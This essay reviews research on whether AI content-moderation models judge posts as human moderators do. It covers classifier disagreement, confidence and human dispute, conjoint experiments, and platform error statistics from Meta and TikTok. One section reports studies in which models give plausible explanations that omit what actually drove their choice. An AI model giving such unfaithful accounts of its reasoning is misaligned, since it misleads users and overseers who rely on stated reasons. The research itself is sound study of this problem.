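Eight of the nine classifiers came from the same base model, each trained on a different public dataset. The low agreement therefore probably reflects differences in how those datasets were collected and how their makers defined offensive language.

Crowd workers then rated 2,310 of the comments. Democrats, Republicans and Independents agreed with each other more than any group agreed with any classifier, but the highest kappa between two groups was only 0.43. The sample favoured the human groups in this comparison because many comments were chosen for having split the classifiers almost evenly. On those comments, the average classifier can match a human verdict only about half the time.

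In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven commercial and open systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and usually added a call to exclude or harm the group. Average hate scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 for Mistral's.

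Each system has its own threshold for flagging a sentence, so these scores are not removal rates. Mistral's service flagged sentences above 0.63 and OpenAI's flagged them above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's flagged a sentence it scored at 0.5. The results for positive sentences are easier to interpret. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Apparently, a slur or the name of an extremist group is enough for some systems to rate a sentence as hateful, but not for others.

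Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, so the test compares the models' default standards. A written policy might make their judgements more similar, although Gemma and Qwen sometimes applied the same Bluesky policy differently. The sentences had no human labels, so the study cannot show which system's judgements are closest to a moderator's. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that they are now comparing the systems with human perceptions. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

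*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) includes human labels for tweets containing slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. It compared GPT-4o and Llama 3 with the moderation models from the same two companies. On tweets with a homophobic slur, all four models had low agreement with the annotators. Agreement was above chance for both models from one company and below chance for both from the other. The specialised models had no consistent advantage over the general ones. A second model from the same developer may therefore be less of an independent check than it seems.

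### Steady and wrong

A model that flags every post is perfectly consistent. Some of the models in Hu's test flagged nearly every post, and their error rates barely changed from run to run.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained to reason first | 16.5% | 20.8% | 81.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
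| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 85.6% |

Llama flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Repeating either test would have given the same result, so it would not have revealed the error.

Which type of error matters more depends on the share of posts that are harmful. Gemma was more accurate than OLMo on this balanced test, but if only 2% of a service's posts were harmful, Gemma would misclassify 27% of all posts and OLMo 11%. The reference labels come from the benchmarks, which define harm differently, not from any platform's moderators.

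### Whether models are unsure where people disagree

A platform can send posts to a person when its model is unsure. This may catch the model's mistakes and identify disputed posts, but a model's confidence can help with one of these without helping with the other.

Every general-purpose model that Hu tested made fewer errors when it was more confident. Gemma's error rate was 17.3% overall but 8.4% on the half of the items where it was most confident. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25% on the same measure. All of these models were overconfident, which Hu corrected by dividing each model's log-odds by the constant that fitted best. This reduced a confidence of 99% to 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. The correction does not change any decision or the ranking of items by confidence, so a platform that reviews the tenth of posts where the model is least confident would still review the same ones.

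In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) examined whether a model's confidence also reveals human disagreement. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, with extra weight on those the raters disagreed about. An unnamed System One model, the same kind as Jev and Laya, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six were about features such as insults and threats, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted someone.

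If *p* is the probability that a comment is toxic, the model's uncertainty is 1 − |2*p* − 1|, which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. Yadav tested how well this measure identified the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to disagreement, with a ROC AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, and a rank correlation of −0.04. A platform that sent the quarter of these comments with the highest uncertainty to human reviewers would probably find about as many disputed ones as if it had chosen at random.

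The comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" shows how a disputed post can escape review. The model gave it a toxicity score of 0.96, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. The error was also stable, since the model's scores for the same comment had a standard deviation of 0.009 over five repeats.

Yadav obtained a better signal by averaging the model's uncertainty over its answers to the six questions about features, which gave a ROC AUC of 0.75. However, the questions mirror the categories that the Civil Comments raters used, and the ROC AUC was only 0.52 on a hate speech dataset from another source. A smaller comparison used 435 comments that several systems had scored.

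| System | ROC AUC for disagreement, own uncertainty | ROC AUC for disagreement, six features |
|---|---|---|
| System One model | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| Perspective | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The classifiers trained on Civil Comments were the most sensitive to disagreement, which is expected because their scores were fitted to human labels. They may also have been trained on these same comments, which would inflate their results. Yadav also tested 14 frontier language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but used only 56 comments and measured accuracy and calibration, not sensitivity to disagreement. The finding about disagreement therefore rests mainly on one System One model.

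Although the model's confidence missed disputes, sending the comments it was least confident about to human reviewers reduced the overall penalty in Yadav's scoring, whereas the feature-based signal did no better than chance. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one and 0.5 for a human review. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.5, so a review saves nothing. If a sixth of them do, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected penalty of 0.83, and a review saves the most. The confidence signal worked partly by luck, because the model exaggerated toxicity so much that its least confident score, 0.5, corresponded to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which is close to the one-sixth at which a review saves the most.

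Other studies disagree about how closely models' uncertainty matches people's. Lai and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with annotator disagreement for four small language models on four moderation datasets. Some of that rise may come from the measure, which compares the model's prediction with each annotator's label and so can rise when annotators disagree, even if the model's own probabilities stay the same. When the models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) found that several language models performed poorly but were about equally confident whatever the type of post.

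### Predicting which moderators will disagree

*Venire* instead predicts each moderator's vote. Since logs contain few disagreements to learn from, the developers trained a small language model on comments, each paired with a code for the moderator who had decided it. The model predicts how every member of the team would vote on a new comment. The disagreement score is the share of pairs of predicted votes that differ.

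The developers first tested this on the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, where five people had rated each comment. The model had to identify comments on which the raters had split three to two. Its ROC AUC was 0.69 without information on who had rated the comment and 0.74 with it. Accuracy was 70% and 73% respectively, but 70% of the comments had no such split, so always predicting no split would also have been 70% accurate.

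The second test was closer to real moderation. Thirty-four crowd workers applied r/changemyview's rule against rudeness, following its detailed guidelines. Each of the 3,280 training comments received one decision, as in a moderation log, and ten people judged each of the 200 test comments. The ROC AUC for predicting disagreement fell to 0.63. The model's accuracy was 62%, the same as for crowd workers who forecast whether others would agree. The reported precision and recall imply that about 61% of cases had high agreement, so neither the model nor the people did much better than always predicting high agreement.

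Even weak predictions can make panels more efficient. In simulations, a panel added a second opinion to the first person's decision, and a third if those two differed. Sending about 30% of the survey comments to panels brought decisions almost as close to the majority view as sending all of them. For the rudeness rule, about 60% had to be sent. The best method chose comments on which the first person's decision differed from the predicted majority. Choosing the comments with the highest disagreement scores found more disputes than random selection but hardly improved consistency, because extra votes on an evenly split question can produce either result.

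The developers later trained a version on 3,369 real decisions from r/changemyview's log. It predicted decisions on the 200 test comments with 75% accuracy, but the developers did not test how well it predicted disputes among the real moderators. Six moderators from other communities tried it, and most considered starting a panel when its prediction differed from their own decision.

### More consistent than a human team

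Human moderation teams are not very consistent. *Venire* cites two studies in which moderators who reviewed old Reddit comments contradicted the recorded decision 26% and 28% of the time. A model that always gives its most probable answer would treat identical comments identically. Users could learn more easily what a rule allows and would have less reason to feel singled out. A repeated error is also easier to find than an occasional one, and correcting the model fixes it for everyone.

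Consistency also means that a model applies a disputed standard as a fixed rule. Suppose that 40% of a team would remove a certain kind of joke. Individual moderators handling ten such jokes would remove about four, whereas a model will remove all ten or none. Removing none would follow the majority, but the minority's view would no longer affect any decision. If the model removes all ten, perhaps because of the seed used in training, people who make such jokes will always have them removed, even though most of the team would allow them.

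Gomez and colleagues connect this to the "algorithmic leviathan", a system with excessive control over people's freedoms. They argue that a platform cannot justify a removal by its rules if an equally accurate model would have kept the post. Arbitrary differences between models are harder to defend than the chance users already face when a platform assigns their posts to one moderator or another, because a moderator can give a reason that a colleague can dispute, and nobody can justify choosing one random seed over another.

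The objection matters most for reclaimed slurs and satire, especially if many sites buy the same service, because they will then all wrongly remove the same posts. Fasching and Lelkes recommend using common benchmarks and combining several models to reduce the differences between systems. That would make moderation more predictable but leave users with fewer sites that apply a different standard.

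## Experiments on how the judgement is reached

Changing a post can reveal whether a moderator and a model base their decisions on the same things, which comparing their decisions on the original post alone cannot. If the moderator's decision depends on who used a slur and the model's depends only on the slur, changing the author may change only the moderator's decision.

### Estimating the weight of each feature

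Conjoint experiments apply this idea to many features at once. Researchers build invented posts from randomly chosen parts and ask people to pick one post from each pair. Because the parts vary independently, posts with, say, an approving reply are on average the same in every other respect as posts without one, so any difference in how often people pick them is the average effect of the reply. If people picked 54% of the posts with an approving reply and 48% of the others, the reply added six percentage points. Researchers can calculate the same effects from a model's choices and compare them with people's, without needing a correct answer for any pair.

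The sociologist Thomas Davidson ran an experiment of this kind on hate speech and reported it in two papers. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compared people's choices with those of vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested newer models and measured how much effort each decision took.

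The posts looked like screenshots from X, formerly Twitter. Each contained one of seven kinds of language: no slur, a generic insult, a sexist slur, an anti-White slur, a reclaimed anti-Black slur, a homophobic slur or a racist slur. The posts also varied in swearing (two options), topic (five), the author's apparent race and gender (five, including anonymous), replies (three) and number of likes (two). That makes 2,100 combinations, and each topic and each identity had ten versions, which brings the total to 210,000 posts. Each of 1,854 US adults saw 15 random pairs of posts along with X's policy on hateful conduct, and picked the post in each pair that was more likely to violate it.

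In the first paper, the larger and more advanced models took context into account in ways that closely matched people's choices. Biases about demographic groups and particular words remained, especially in smaller models. Instructions could make the models more sensitive to context but could not make them ignore it, and some models responded especially strongly to visual signs of the author's identity. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* used the same method on GPT-4o and found that it largely followed human norms about when members of a marginalised group may reuse a slur.

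These results are better evidence than an agreement rate that models reproduce human judgement, because they show that models and people responded to some of the same considerations. But each weight is an average across participants. If half of them treated swearing as a reason to pick a post and the other half as a reason not to, the effects would cancel out, and a model that ignored swearing would appear to match people although it matched none of them.

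### Response times and reasoning length

In the second paper, Davidson tested six reasoning models, which generate a chain of thought (intermediate working in text) before they answer. The models judged the same 27,810 pairs as the participants. Davidson recorded how long each person took to click and how many tokens (words or parts of words) each model used in its chain of thought.

The choice can be quick when one post contains a clearly worse slur. When both posts contain the same slur, the choice depends on other features, so Davidson expected it to take both people and models more effort. Randomly assigning the slurs set the difficulty of each pair in advance, so Davidson didn't have to infer it from people's response times.

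People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same kind of language. All six models also reasoned for longer.

| Model | Extra tokens, same kind of language | Correlation with people's times, single pairs | Correlation with people's times, grouped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 107% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 | 142% | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Kimi-VL | 194% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
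| Grok 4 | 222% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 306% | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The correlations for single pairs are low. At a correlation of 0.19, the length of a model's reasoning accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's times. Much of that variation is unrelated to the difficulty of the choice, because some people read slowly or lose concentration. Even after an adjustment for differences between people and for practice, the features of the posts explained only 6.6% of the variation, so a predictor that captured the separate effect of every feature would reach a correlation of only √0.066, or about 0.26.

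The grouped figures compare averages for the 28 possible combinations of two kinds of language. Each combination has about 967 pairs, enough for individual variation to mostly cancel out. Averaging alone does not explain the high correlations, because when Davidson sorted the pairs into 28 groups at random, the correlations averaged only 0.14 to 0.18. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a good guide to which kinds of choice people find difficult, but it does little to predict how long a particular person will spend on a particular pair.

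### A rule that only compares slurs

The models picked the same post as the participant in 68.5% (Kimi-VL) to 80.8% (Gemini) of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was between 75% and 95% on the fifth of pairs where each model reasoned least, and between 51% and 63% on the fifth where it reasoned most.

The rule "pick the post with the worse slur" could produce much of this agreement. Davidson ranked the seven kinds of language by how offensive people find them. When the two posts were at least three places apart in the ranking, Gemini, o3, Grok and Qwen picked the more offensive one at least 98% of the time, so their agreement with people on these pairs was within two percentage points of the rule's. If all seven kinds are equally likely, about 41% of pairs are that far apart. The models' choices on those pairs cannot show whether they used the context at all.

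Gemma and Kimi-VL did worse than the rule on the same pairs because they favoured whichever post came first. They picked the first post in 61% and 66% of all pairs, respectively, compared with 49% for people. No moderator would accept the order of two posts as a reason to remove one, but the agreement rates alone would show only somewhat lower scores, not this bias.

The rule gives no answer for the one pair in seven where both posts contain the same kind of language. On these pairs, the models agreed with people only 49% to 60% of the time. This does not prove that the models judged badly, because the agreement ceiling may be low for such close choices. Nobody can calculate that ceiling, since only one person judged each pair. A researcher could test whether the models' choices were reasonable by having 20 people judge each of a few hundred such pairs.

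A difference in the instructions may also have lowered agreement. People picked the post more likely to violate the policy, while the models had to pick which post to prioritise for manual review. One explanation from Gemini cited a post's 26 likes and a supportive reply, with the conclusion "Higher engagement equals higher potential harm." Popularity does not make a post more likely to break a rule against hate speech, though it is a sensible reason to review the post sooner.

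### Similar effort without a similar process

The high correlations for grouped pairs do not show that models reach decisions as people do, because the difference in rank between two kinds of language predicts people's response times about as well, and calculating it involves no reasoning about authors, topics or replies. Based on Davidson's estimates for the 28 combinations, this difference has a correlation of about −0.91 with response times, with people taking longer when the two kinds are closer in rank. Without the seven combinations in which both posts contain the same kind of language, the correlation is about −0.87, compared with 0.72 to 0.88 for the models.

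A person and a model could also slow down for different reasons. The person may be wondering whether a post's author belongs to the group that the slur insults, while the model lists every feature of both posts. Davidson acknowledges that models may have learned during training to reason at greater length about ambiguous comparisons, and that some of the text they generate may not affect the decision. The paper aims to show only that models spend more effort where people do.

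Effort was distributed differently for people and models. The times people took formed a single cluster, but for five of the six models, reasoning lengths formed two clusters, short when the slurs were far apart in the ranking and long when they were close. These models may switch between two ways of deciding, but a single process could produce the same pattern if it received a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

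Davidson suggests that platforms could use the length of a model's reasoning to choose cases for human review. This could work even if the model's process is nothing like a person's. Reasoning length would be more reliable for identifying difficult kinds of post than difficult individual posts. It might not find the cases on which moderators disagree, because the experiment measured how long people took, not whether they disagreed.

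### Testing whether models make the right distinctions

A functional test checks whether a model can make a particular distinction. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, has 29 such tests for hate speech, with 3,728 short test cases in total. Some cases express hatred, while others use similar words without hatred, for example in a negated sentence or in a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. A model that flags both the insult and the reply is reacting to the words and missing how the writer uses them. This error would barely change the overall score on a benchmark with few such replies.

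Failing a functional test is more informative than passing one. The test cases are written to have clear answers, so a model that passes may still weigh considerations differently from a moderator when the answer is unclear. HateCheck has also been public for five years, so newer models may have been trained on its cases.

A related test keeps the post the same and changes the rule. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four language models one criterion at a time: appearance (prominent offensive wording), intention (the author's harmful intent) or demonstration (methods or details that a reader could copy).

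A model can ignore the criterion it is given and still score fairly well on each one. Suppose it flags three posts under both the appearance criterion and the intention criterion. If the first post breaks both criteria, the second only the appearance criterion and the third only the intention criterion, the model is right about two of the three posts under each criterion but gives the right pair of answers for only one post. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored pairs of answers, and did so separately for texts where the two criteria required different answers.

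Existing datasets do not label the three criteria separately, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features. Fixed formulas then converted the scores into labels. A text breaks the intention criterion if it scores above 3 for both harmful themes and approval, and its approval score exceeds its neutrality score by more than 2. A news report that quotes a threat might score 8 for harmful themes, 1 for approval and 9 for neutrality, so it would not break the criterion.

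On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that broke the appearance criterion but only 33% of those that broke the intention criterion. Its accuracy was nonetheless lower on appearance (63%) than on intention (91%). Accuracy on appearance fell because the model flagged a lot of mild wording. Accuracy on intention was high because few comments broke that criterion, at most about 13% judging from these figures. The same model caught 90% of intention violations in a dataset from OpenAI, so the weakness depends on the material. The clearest failures came when the intention and demonstration criteria required different answers, because the models often gave the same answer to both.

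Some of these apparent failures may be errors in the labels. On the OpenAI dataset, the labels derived from GPT-4.1's scores agreed with the original human labels 86% of the time for appearance, 75% for intention and 70% for demonstration. Zhang and colleagues also report that the derived labels agreed substantially with several human annotators on a sample. A platform could avoid the problem by having its own moderators judge the same posts under one rule at a time.

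Dividing a judgement into parts can also bring a model's output closer to people's. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) had language models assess separate attributes of comments, then combined the results in a regression that took the models' confidence into account. This explained up to 71% of the variation in human-derived hate speech scores and did better than asking the models for a verdict directly. But the regression learned from the human scores how much each attribute should count, so people effectively supplied the judgement about what the attributes add up to.

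### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it identifies what determined the decision. In the invented example, the classifier removed the Mill Lane post mainly because of the words "you cowards". If the forum told the author that his post called for an attack on a house, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that cited "you cowards" would be faithful, but few moderators would consider those words a good reason for removal.

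HateXplain, in which crowd workers highlighted the words behind their labels, lets researchers measure both qualities. To measure plausibility, they compare the words that most influenced a classifier with the words that people highlighted. To measure faithfulness, they change the post and see how the classifier's probability for its chosen label changes:

- Comprehensiveness = probability for the whole post − probability without the influential words
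- Sufficiency = probability for the whole post − probability for the influential words alone

Suppose the Mill Lane classifier scores the whole post 0.93, the post without "you cowards" 0.30, and "you cowards" alone 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.63 (0.93 − 0.30) and sufficiency is 0.03 (0.93 − 0.90). A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so these figures would confirm that the two words largely determined the decision.

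HateXplain (Mathew et al., 2021) found that even classifiers that labelled posts well did not score highly on plausibility or faithfulness. The faithfulness measures are imperfect because deleting words can leave an unnatural sentence, which the classifier may misjudge for other reasons. Highlighting the same words as people also does not prove that a classifier judges posts as they do, because Muhumuza and colleagues found that workers who disagreed about whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive had mostly highlighted overlapping words.

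Explanations in full sentences are harder to check. Davidson and two assistants recorded which features appeared in 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning about pairs of posts. When the two posts contained different kinds of language, every summary mentioned the slur and 78% mentioned the topic. When the language was the same, 95% mentioned the topic, and more summaries mentioned likes and replies. In one of these pairs, both posts contained the same racist slur. The justification in the summary was that one author appeared to be a White woman insulting film executives, while the other appeared to be a Black woman praising a basketball play.

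A thoughtful moderator might give the same reason, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The posts differed in author, topic and tone, and the summary isn't enough to tell which of these changed the decision. Davidson accepts that the explanations may be rationalisations. They were also only summaries, because Google did not provide Gemini's full chain of thought.

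In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. A model that favours the first of two posts could likewise justify its choice by citing a slur, and a reader would have no way to detect the influence of the order.

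Researchers can use the conjoint design to test a model's written explanations. If a model attributes its choice to the number of likes, they can swap the likes between the two posts and run the model again. If the choice never changes in such cases, the likes were probably not the deciding factor. Other work scores the explanations themselves. *HateXScore* (2026), for example, evaluates the reasoning that seven language models give for their hate speech labels on six datasets, including HateXplain and HateCheck.

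Loru, Nudo and colleagues compared the steps of a judgement more directly in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), although they studied the reliability of news sites and not moderation. Six language models and a group of non-experts followed the same procedure, in which they chose criteria, retrieved content and justified a rating. The models' ratings largely agreed with those of professional rating organisations, but the models relied on different criteria from the non-experts. Loru and colleagues suggest that associations between words may have influenced the models where people would consider the context. The difference could also partly be one between experts and laypeople, since the models' ratings resembled those of experts but their criteria were compared only with those of non-experts. Testing this would require recording the experts' criteria as well.

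### Whether matching decisions is enough

*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that removing the right posts is enough in easy cases at most, so in hard cases it matters that a model reaches its decisions differently from a moderator. In easy cases, which have a clear answer, moderation should be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree about the answer, so a platform cannot justify its decision by claiming it was correct. It has to give good reasons and let users take part in the process, much as a court does. According to the paper, language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions and finding context for human reviewers.

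Davidson's results partly support using models to find hard cases, since the models reasoned longest on the kinds of pairs where people took longest. But a model will miss some hard cases. For example, the System One model Yadav tested was confident about some comments that divided human raters.

A fluent explanation can make a decision look legitimate even if the stated reason played no part in reaching it. Human moderators may rationalise too, and a court's written reasons can be valuable even if they leave out what first persuaded the judge. For a user who appeals, the important question is whether disproving the stated reason would change the outcome. A tester can check this by adding context that disproves the reason and asking the model to decide again.

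In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object that language models rely on a "warped mirror of past language", while the meaning of words changes with time and community. The paper contains no experiment, but researchers could test this claim by comparing how often a model agrees with moderators on comments that use recently coined terms and on comments that use established ones. Human moderators also learned their language in the past, but those who belong to a community keep learning from it. A platform may solve part of the problem by giving a model new definitions and the surrounding thread, but someone still has to notice that a word's meaning has changed.

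Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a removal, and that communities lose expertise when their members stop applying the rules themselves. Volunteers revise their rules after discussing difficult cases. If a model takes over this work, the volunteers may start writing rules to suit the model. These objections would hold even if the model reproduced the moderators' judgement perfectly, so they support keeping people involved in moderation but don't show that models judge differently from people.

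The main argument for asking only that a model match human decisions is that frontline reviewers exercise little judgement for it to reproduce. Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that platforms largely forbid these reviewers to use discretion. Policy teams can consider a platform's broader priorities, but they have time for only a tiny fraction of cases. The paper's two lead authors work for the company behind CoPE and so have an interest in this argument, although it fits other descriptions of how large platforms write their policies.

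Moderators still use discretion when the rules forbid it. In *Transcript*, Iyer (2024) reproduces a talk by David Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies. Willner says that moderators read the rules, use them a few times and then work from an approximate memory of them. He adds that a moderator who makes a thousand decisions a day usually can't explain one of them the next day. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, reviewers removed photos of people kissing and holding hands because they understood "sexually explicit" differently from the people who wrote the rule.

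Willner also recalls that 12 Facebook employees, after a year of such work, agreed only about 40% of the time on which images to report as child sexual abuse material. He does not say how he calculated this. If all 12 agreed on 40% of the images, each could still have given the usual answer about 93% of the time, since 0.93 to the 12th power is roughly 0.4. Either way, experienced reviewers were using their own interpretations on a subject where most people would expect a clear answer.

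These examples weaken the case for training a model on reviewers' decisions. Iyer quotes Willner, who describes conventional classifiers as "just a mathematical simulation of the results" that a person would produce. Such a classifier also copies reviewers' misreadings, so a platform that wants its code enforced should test the model against the code rather than against reviewers' decisions. The argument from discretion doesn't apply to volunteer moderators on Reddit, who often write their own rules and may make exceptions to them.

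## Error rates and complaints from platforms in use

Platforms are in the best position to compare models with moderators, because they can see all their traffic, the context of each post and their own reviewers' decisions. But they publish only a few summary figures, and they choose most of the definitions used in them.

### Language models in place of reviewers at Meta

In January 2025 Meta blamed automation for many wrongful removals. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes the company's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who wrote that scanning automatically for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes". Meta then focused its automated scanning on severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud. Later that year the company reported that large language models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas, according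 to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply reviewers. The systems would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people would still play a key role in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says they work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

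Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to reach at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta trains these models on its reviewers' past decisions, so they learn from human judgements as trained classifiers do.

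The March announcement gave no overall comparison with human reviewers. Meta later gave one to the Financial Times and, in November, to the Guardian. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reproduces the statement to the Guardian, in which Meta said that in the latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations.

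Meta was responding to employees who told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that wrongly moderated users now find it harder to get help, and that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. These employees see cases that outsiders do not, but they gave no error rate. They may also notice the new system's failures more than the old one's because their colleagues are losing their jobs.

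Some of the best-known recent errors reveal little about the language models. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. According to Wallace, the company eventually blamed security software that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. Such software reacts to patterns of activity, so its mistake is not evidence of whether a model understands posts as a moderator would.

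### What the 13% leaves out

A 13% reduction in errors is hard to interpret without the human error rate. If reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, the AI gets 8.7% wrong and makes 130 fewer mistakes per 10,000 decisions. If reviewers get 2% wrong, the AI gets 1.74% wrong and makes 26 fewer. The 10% increase in violations found is also hard to interpret without the share that reviewers find. If reviewers find 50 of every 100 violations, the AI finds 55, and if they find 80, it finds 88.

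The word "mistakes" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the number of wrongful removals or the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. The AI finds 10% more violations, so it correctly removes 990 posts instead of 900. If the number of wrongful removals is 13% lower, the AI makes 87. If the share is 13% lower, falling from 10% to 8.7%, the AI makes about 94 wrongful removals, or 6% fewer than the reviewers.

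In Meta's tests, the most experienced reviewers decide what counts as a mistake. If they misread the policy in the same way, a model scores better by copying their misreading.

An AI can also have a lower average error rate than human reviewers and still do worse in some languages. Suppose the reviewers' error rate is 10% on both English and non-English posts, while the AI's is 8% on English posts and 15% on the rest. If 90% of the test posts are in English, the AI's overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers', although it makes 50% more mistakes than they do outside English. Meta's figure and the employees' account could therefore both be correct.

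The 13% average can also hide differences between kinds of content. If the AI still makes 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation, it must have improved much less on other kinds, and it may have become worse at judging some, such as harassment.

### Wrongful removals and missed violations

Meta also publishes the precision of its live enforcement, which *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of content the company acted on that broke its rules. Meta estimates this by having people relabel samples of this content. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was wrong.

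The error rate looks much smaller as a share of all content than as a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at about one in ten removals, but less than one in 1,000 pieces of content. Both figures describe the same mistakes, and the second is lower mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for that quarter, together more than half a million a day.

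Precision figures can't confirm the claim that the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, because they cover decisions by both reviewers and software. Instagram's precision was above 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so it may have risen by up to five points since then, but the language models may not have caused any rise.

A platform can also raise its precision by removing fewer posts. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and then stops removing the 200 most doubtful ones, of which 60 were acceptable. Of the remaining 800 removals, 40 are wrong, so precision rises from 90% to 95%, but 140 violations now stay up. Meta has made large cuts of this kind. One analysis found that it reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The analysis is cited in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, which is part of a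 Danish government ministry.

Prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that break its rules, gives some indication of what the company misses. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, it fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. A fall in prevalence is better evidence of a benefit than a rise in precision, because a platform cannot lower prevalence just by removing fewer posts.

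Measured prevalence depends on who labels the samples. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for several kinds of violation, largely because reviewers labelled the samples differently. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. The fall in measured nudity may therefore come partly from the new method. If the models that enforce the rules and the models that measure prevalence miss the same violations, those posts will stay up and also be missing from the estimate.

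### Accuracy figures required by EU law

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. The largest platforms report twice a year. They have had to use standard templates since July 2025 and published the first reports in this format in February 2026.

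A change in what a platform counts can affect its reported figures. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today (2026) reports about 104 million, 94.1% of them automated and without human review. Much of the increase probably comes from comments, which TikTok had begun to include in the total, according to Global Dating Insights.

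Global Dating Insights also reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions. If reviewers checked a random sample, about 2.4% of the decisions were wrong. At that rate, the automated removals in the first half of 2026 would include over two million mistakes. The real error rate could be much higher if the checks covered only decisions that users had challenged and TikTok counted all others as correct.

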